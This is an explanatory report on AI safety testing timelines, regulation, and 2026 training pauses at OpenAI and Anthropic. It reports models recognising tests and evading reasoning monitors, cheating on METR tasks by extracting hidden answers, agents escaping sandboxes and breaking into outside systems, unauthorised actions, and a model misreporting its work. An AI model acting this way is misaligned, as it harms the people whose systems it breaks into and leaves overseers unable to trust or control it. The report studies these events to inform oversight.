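| Tests for dangerous abilities | Designing tests, recruiting people, first measurements | A check that the final model is not more capable |
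| Adversarial testing | Most attacks on the model | Tests of the finished product |
| Alignment tests | Building scenarios, looking for early warnings | Final results, because post-training changes behaviour |
| Outside evaluation | Agreements, access, most tests | Confirmation on the version for release |
| Safeguards | Building and attacking separate filters | Tests of the filters and the final model together |
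| Decision and report | Drafting | The final results |

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that it gave outside evaluators both early checkpoints and final release candidates of its o3 model. Testing early checkpoints saves time but creates extra work if the final candidates behave differently.

### Testing times since GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model in March 2023. The Financial Times later reported that the testing period lasted six months. OpenAI was also adjusting the model's behaviour during that time, so the evaluation alone did not add six months.

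No later model has a documented pre-release testing period that long. The times below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled the list from system cards and evaluators' reports, and miclchen spot-checked it. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit, and UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

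| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
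| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures measure how long one outside team had to test, and the developer's own tests may have lasted much longer. Many developers disclose no times, so the list may not be typical. Still, the listed testing periods have not shrunk steadily since GPT-4. METR had three times as long to test GPT-5 as it had for GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

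Less is public about the models released since April 2026. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26 without saying how long the work took. OpenAI gave the model to selected partners the same day, according to R&D World, and to the public on July 9, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*. The staged launch left 13 days for more testing, but that gap is not evidence that testing delayed the public release.

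### Do launches wait for tests?

Some people think safety evaluation delays the release of finished models, while others say developers set the launch date first and shorten the evaluation to fit.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the clearest example of a release delayed by safety testing. In mid-February 2025, days before the planned release, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help someone make a bioweapon. Staff and outside biosecurity experts began testing it, and offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours to keep to the schedule. Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek that he refused because they would not do a good job that way. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, a delay Amodei called "painful".

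OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and modify, in June 2025 and again in July. Only the second delay was for safety reasons. A week before the new release date, Altman said that OpenAI needed more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. Silicon UK quotes his explanation: "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." With a model that runs only on its own computers, OpenAI can add a filter after release or cut off a user. In the system card for the open-weight models, OpenAI notes that attackers could fine-tune them to remove their refusals, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

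OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the model itself to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside experts reviewed this work over several weeks, and their comments changed the final procedure. The model came out in early August as gpt-oss, about three weeks after its second planned date. Safety may not explain all of that delay, because project head Aidan Clark said the team wanted a model it was proud of "along every axis", which could include its abilities.

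The best-known evidence that developers shorten safety evaluation is an April 2025 Financial Times report. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, the newspaper found that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. A current tester called this "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that people involved with o3 described less thorough tests and too few resources. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

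Both accounts may be right. METR had at least 15 days with o3, so not every tester was limited to a few days. Automation also shortens some tests much more than others. Software can repeat thousands of runs overnight, but participants in a human trial still need time to write their plans, and experts still need time to design tests for a new kind of ability.

The short testing periods at Anthropic are harder to explain by efficiency. According to miclchen's list, Anthropic said the outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was arranged at "fairly short notice". Four months later, UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. If UK AISI had started on the same date and taken 20 working days, Anthropic would have had to delay the launch by more than three weeks. Anthropic could have avoided that delay by giving UK AISI an earlier checkpoint, but the final model might then have differed more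 from the tested version. Charnock and colleagues make the same point about longer testing periods in general.

Some outside evaluation now happens after release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. Its report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work is dated February 11, and the outside review by METR (2026) appeared on March 12. Reviewing a model after release avoids delaying the launch, but the review can't stop a dangerous model from being released.

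On this evidence, the launch date usually determines how long outside evaluators get, and evaluation delays a release mainly when a late result is alarming or the release would be irreversible. However, companies may have held back other models for testing without disclosing it. Cancelling a release or pausing training can cause much longer delays, but those are responses to a failed check or an incident.

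### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation takes longer when a model can tell it is being tested, because its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed such awareness in about 13% of the tests run by an automated system, according to G4Media's *Cred că mă testați*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article. In one test, the model said it thought it was being tested and asked the testers to be honest about it. Anthropic concluded that it urgently needed more realistic scenarios, and acknowledged that earlier models might have recognised tests and played along.

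Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary situations but never when it recognises a test. Testers will measure 1% if it recognises half of the tests and 0.2% if it recognises nine in ten. In the second case, they might conclude that the model is ten times safer than it is.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In tests, the rate at which o3 secretly withheld or distorted information fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may have come from the model getting better at recognising when it is being tested.

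Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the model's release. In early trials the model often remarked that it was being tested, and Apollo decided that it would learn little without new experiments. It expected these to take a significant amount of time, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model anyway, so the need for new experiments led to a missing assessment instead of a delay.

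Cheating on tests causes similar trouble. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The model exploited bugs in the test software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup.

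| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reliable |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. A better measurement would have needed tasks the model could not cheat on. METR also fears that further training could teach models to hide misbehaviour better, and that evaluators would struggle to detect this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

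### What the rules require

None of the main American or European rules sets a fixed minimum testing period. The EU comes closest, with an AI Act that requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and a *Code of Practice for GPAI* that explains how. The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators presume companies following it comply with the Act.

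Companies that sign the Code must give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, though Charnock and colleagues call this a requirement in one passage. This part of the Code does not specify that the 20 days must come after training ends, so a developer could fit them in earlier without delaying the release.

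In the table of outside tests, only GPT-5 might have met that standard. METR first received access four weeks before release, although its evaluation took three weeks.

The Code also requires outside evaluation unless the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed a full assessment, or an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds no qualified evaluator. The European think tank interface called compulsory outside assessment arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting of the Code. Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and its risks before release, according to Zacherl's (2025) unofficial online edition, *Code of Practice*.

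American state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. None of these requirements specifies how many days a developer must test a model.

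The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists its signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that they have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An audit of a company's controls does not have to coincide with a launch, so it need not delay one unless the auditors find something the company has to fix first.

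### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, outside evaluators have also begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI for longer periods. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions.

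OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

Their access is narrower than Altman promised in September, according to researchers who spoke to NPR. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

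This arrangement could remove some of the time pressure, because evaluators who already have access and know the systems can study a model during training instead of starting a week before launch. It also fits METR's January 2025 argument that testing just before launch is not enough, because developers use models internally before release and those models can already be dangerous.

But thorough evaluation takes longer than most launch schedules allow. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing only OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. Six people will spend four months on Apollo's assessment, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Neither company has said it will delay a model's release until the evaluators finish.

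## What happens when a model fails a safety check?

A failed safety check can stop a developer from releasing a finished model, from using it inside the company, or from training the next one. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped all three kinds of work, though Anthropic's longest pause was not preceded by a failed check. Their pauses in training lasted from 11 days to at least six weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

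### How a test result becomes a stop

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous ability. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one rated Critical could open up new routes. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, which can delay its launch. A Critical model needs them during development too, so a Critical rating can interrupt training.

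OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI acts before it has proof that a model has reached a given level. It tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it could not rule out a Critical rating, because conclusive tests take time and staff would otherwise keep working with an unprotected model. Some stops will turn out to have been unnecessary under this approach. For example, Anthropic's extra tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed that the model was less capable than staff had feared.

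The framework tracks only three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that lies about its work would not trigger it, so OpenAI also relies on other rules. One is the safety case, an argument from stated assumptions that a particular activity is safe. If an incident disproves an assumption, the activity must stop until engineers repair the argument. Another is the release standard, under which OpenAI expects a model to be honest and to stay within its permissions. The framework led to the August restrictions on Astra, a failed safety case led to the September pause, and the release standard led to the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

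### August: Astra and the halted training runs

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its leading models from doing research work that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately.

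OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it disclosed on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described this pause as still to come, but OpenAI wrote about it in the past tense. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold on August 18.

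By then OpenAI also had reason to be cautious about Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the July incident. On August 7 it announced that, after recent tests, it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

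OpenAI restarted the large RL run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company called it "the large frontier RL run that was previously paused", so it is almost certainly the run that OpenAI had described ten days earlier as its largest. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

On that day OpenAI also confirmed a rating of Critical for Astra, the first model it had rated at that level. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the training data might have included material from the benchmark, OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected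 browser and operating system.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were strong enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, engineers planted forbidden targets in a simulated environment. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is more reassuring the more tests were run.

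OpenAI released Astra in September as GPT-6 Astra. It had not announced a release date, so the length of the delay is unknown, but the release came less than eight weeks after the first warning. The company shortened the wait by restricting the release. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI warned that its monitoring might sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks.

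### The lasting cost of monitoring

OpenAI previously monitored its leading RL runs but not every training run and test in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

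OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers, where inference means running a model to produce output. In RL, this is the part in which the model attempts its tasks. If these attempts take up 80% of a run's computing, monitoring would add 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% to the total, and a 30-day run on the same chips would take almost 35 days. Over 88 days of such training, monitoring would add as much time as the two-week pause, and it would add more with every new run.

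### Anthropic's stop in August

Anthropic initially said it did not need a similar pause, because its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, on August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped some of its own training.

In three incidents in July, Claude models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic stopped its external cyber tests, briefly paused internal ones and shut down its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). Anthropic also added software that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Most RL work had resumed by the time of the statement, but some higher-risk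 environments still needed a manual review or a software update. The shutdown must have begun before about mid-August, so it was probably under way when Anthropic said that it needed no pause.

### September: 11 days without frontier training

On September 20, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case no longer held, because it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's report that it stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

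Some stories, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, date the incident to September 2, which is probably a misprint for September 20. OpenAI said it had resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, The Tribune reported, which puts the start of the pause on September 20.

The 11 days seem to count from when OpenAI stopped the affected run. OpenAI decided on the wider pause afterwards, so its other models probably lost slightly less time. If the large run that restarted on August 28 was still going, it stopped again after about three weeks.

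OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident, even though the scoring in that run had correctly penalised the behaviour. That model therefore lost far more than 11 days.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also decided to train its leading models without internet access until better safeguards justify restoring it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the models now practise on stored copies of web pages, so the change need not slow training much once the copies exist.

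### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On September 28, during that pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. This was a different model from the one in the September incident, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had been aiming for an October launch.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at completing difficult tasks, but less reliable at describing what it had done. It also sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

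The two faults may have been hard to separate from the improvement. Jain described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and avoiding "laziness", in which a model gives up when it meets an obstacle (ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Rewarding a model for finishing tasks can also teach it to ignore restrictions that would stop it from finishing.

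News outlets disagreed about whether this was a delay or a cancellation. Beaumont wrote in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, for the Associated Press, that OpenAI was delaying the model, while the Journal reported that it had cancelled the release. Later events support the Journal on GPT-6.1 itself, because the next Astra model released was GPT-6.2, in mid-November. Customers who would have received an improved Astra in October therefore waited two to six weeks longer. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI still planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the faults and use RL to reward the correct behaviour.

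In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

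The results were mixed on the qualities that had kept GPT-6.1 back. Adherence to limits had improved, but honesty about the work had improved less, and had got worse in those two tests. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had, so it does not show how far OpenAI had corrected the faults of GPT-6.1.

Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the underlying problem (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). He wanted evidence that any improvement would hold outside those tests. Such evidence is harder to obtain for GPT-6.2 Astra because, according to the GPT-6.2 system card, the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted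 in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect its model weights (the trained parameters) better against theft and to improve alignment. If it is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI.

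The plan allows a delay much longer than six weeks. For example, a run due to start on November 1 that started on January 31 would be 13 weeks late. Smaller-scale research and development continues in the meantime (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

Anthropic is using the delay to strengthen its safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

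The company had already said in its filing for a stock market listing, published on October 26, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026). The stated reason was protection against theft, one of the two reasons Amodei gave a month later, so this was probably the same delay. Although the headline describes it as a pause, the run had not begun, according to the filing.

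Anthropic has also held back finished models. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company had recently suspended the general release of new frontier models. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic wanted better tools for detecting misuse, and that it separately delayed full internal use of one advanced model for more testing and monitoring. The release hold can't have covered every new model that autumn, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

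Anthropic will experiment with a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It may still use the model for security, alignment and safety research once it has cleared the model for internal use. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without human involvement, and to give researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

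Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days after a large advance in ability, and would let the responsible agency extend the period. If a developer completed such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each new model out of capabilities research for about 12% of the cycle, compared with 50% to 75% under the proposed law. Neither rule would stop that research, because staff could still use older models for it.

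### Why a training pause differs from a late release

Suppose a developer plans to release one model on day 20 and to begin pretraining its successor on day 10. If it holds the first model back for 30 days, that model comes out on day 50, but the successor's schedule need not change. If it instead starts pretraining the successor 30 days late, the first model still comes out on day 20, but the successor may be up to 30 days late. Customers notice a late release straight away, but they may never notice that pretraining started late.

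The two kinds of stop also protect against different dangers. Holding back a release prevents customers from misusing the model, but employees can still use it, and it can still act on its own during tests. The incidents of 2026 happened largely inside the companies, during training and evaluation. A later release date would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its own review. It believes the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the July incident, but they were not in place for the test in which it occurred.

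| Stop in 2026 | Type | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL on its newest models, summer | Pause of two weeks | Some work under stricter controls |
| OpenAI's largest RL run | Held until August 28 | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | Pause of 11 days | Work outside the most capable models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled | Development of later versions from the same base |
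| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Held for at least six weeks | Smaller research, and existing products |

The companies kept working during all of these stops, and slack in their schedules may have made up for some of the lost time. But a company can lose more time than a stop officially lasts, as OpenAI did with the model it abandoned in September.

### Have governments requested any holds?

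No government is known to have requested or ordered any of these stops. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The nearest thing to a government hold was a request from Florida, which was already suing OpenAI. In September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a preliminary injunction that would bar OpenAI, while the case continues, from developing new models without additional safeguards and independent oversight. Unlike the state disclosure laws, such an order would restrict training.

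Amodei's proposed law would give national regulators a similar power. Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would check those assessments. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that the companies are policing themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because the company decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as exempt safety research. Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 but said that such choices should not depend solely on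 a voluntary process.

The companies can answer part of this. The October filing is fairly good evidence that Anthropic did postpone something, and Tech Trenches accepts this. The METR employees who now work inside Anthropic may also be able to check its schedule. But it is easier to check that a pause happened than to check that it achieved its purpose. For example, OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes. Amodei agrees that voluntary commitments are not enough, which is why he is asking for a law.

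A related suspicion is that the announcements are publicity. Anthropic described its pretraining delay to investors as a business risk in October, then presented it as a safety measure in November, 11 days after its shares began trading. It kept releasing products during the autumn. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay.

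A delay can bring a company publicity and still be real and expensive. Anthropic warned in its filing that pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Claude Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that readers can take Amodei's worries at face value and still find weaknesses in his plan. The GPT-6.1 case is also hard to explain as publicity, because OpenAI had to admit that its newest model was less honest than the one before. The new model was better at completing tasks, so safety does not look like a cover for weak results either.

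The third dispute is about rivals, because a developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one that carries on. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and are usually six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese companies.

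Altman replied in August that the whole field needs shared safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime." Amodei proposes a law that binds every American developer, limits on China's access to advanced chips, and stronger protection against model theft. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his longer-term plan, in which democratic countries first coordinate among themselves and then seek agreement with others. Neither of the two most important governments has been receptive. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leadership called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

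Other critics think the stops are far too small. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and considers even Anthropic's best practices inadequate. Amodei's figures lend this view some support. He wrote in September that the danger could be greatly reduced if researchers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability and used it to improve alignment. A six-week stop gives them about a ninth of a year.

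## Have these delays slowed AI development as a whole?

Delays to individual models have probably had little effect on the pace of the field so far. Orion, Claude 3.5 Opus, Behemoth and Gemini 3.5 Pro were all released late or not at all, yet the best available models improved faster in 2025 and 2026 than before. This comparison is inconclusive because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without the delays. The training stops of late 2026 are also too recent to appear in the data.

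### How quickly models improve

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

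P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of 27 hours and b = 1, a model would have a 75% chance on a 9-hour task and an 80% chance on a task of just under 7 hours.

The doubling time has shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks, but the trend sped up in the same years that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were missing their targets. Greenblatt also noted that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps, which suggests that the field did not depend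 on any single run.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

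The larger limitation is that most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and have answers that a program can check. METR's November update added some tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on them. For example, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that the faster progress may not extend to other areas.

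### Anthropic's pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

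The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR is less certain than this interval suggests and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR's figure for models from all developers is lower, at 1.4 times the earlier rate, and is more relevant to the field as a whole. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

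Anthropic sped up even though it withheld Claude Mythos from customers for months and shut down some of its RL environments for several weeks in 2026. The index includes unreleased models, so delaying a release does not lower it. The RL shutdown could have lowered it, but any effect was too small to cancel the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot fully check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) wrote that the report "is missing too much." Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

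### Most forecasts were too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that they were generally too low, which one would not expect if delays had badly slowed the field. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

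| Prediction | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| $90 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
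| AI solves a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standing around 2054 | Median AI researcher, December 2024 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd found that AI progressed at least as fast as most people expected, despite the delays. The delays may still have slowed it, since forecasters may have been too pessimistic about everything else. Only the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months, an error that late models would produce.

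### What six weeks are worth

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining "substantial", according to WPXI. METR's trend gives a way to put a number on it. Six weeks is about 1.38 months, so at a doubling time of 3.6 months it corresponds to a factor of

2^(1.38 / 3.6) ≈ 1.3

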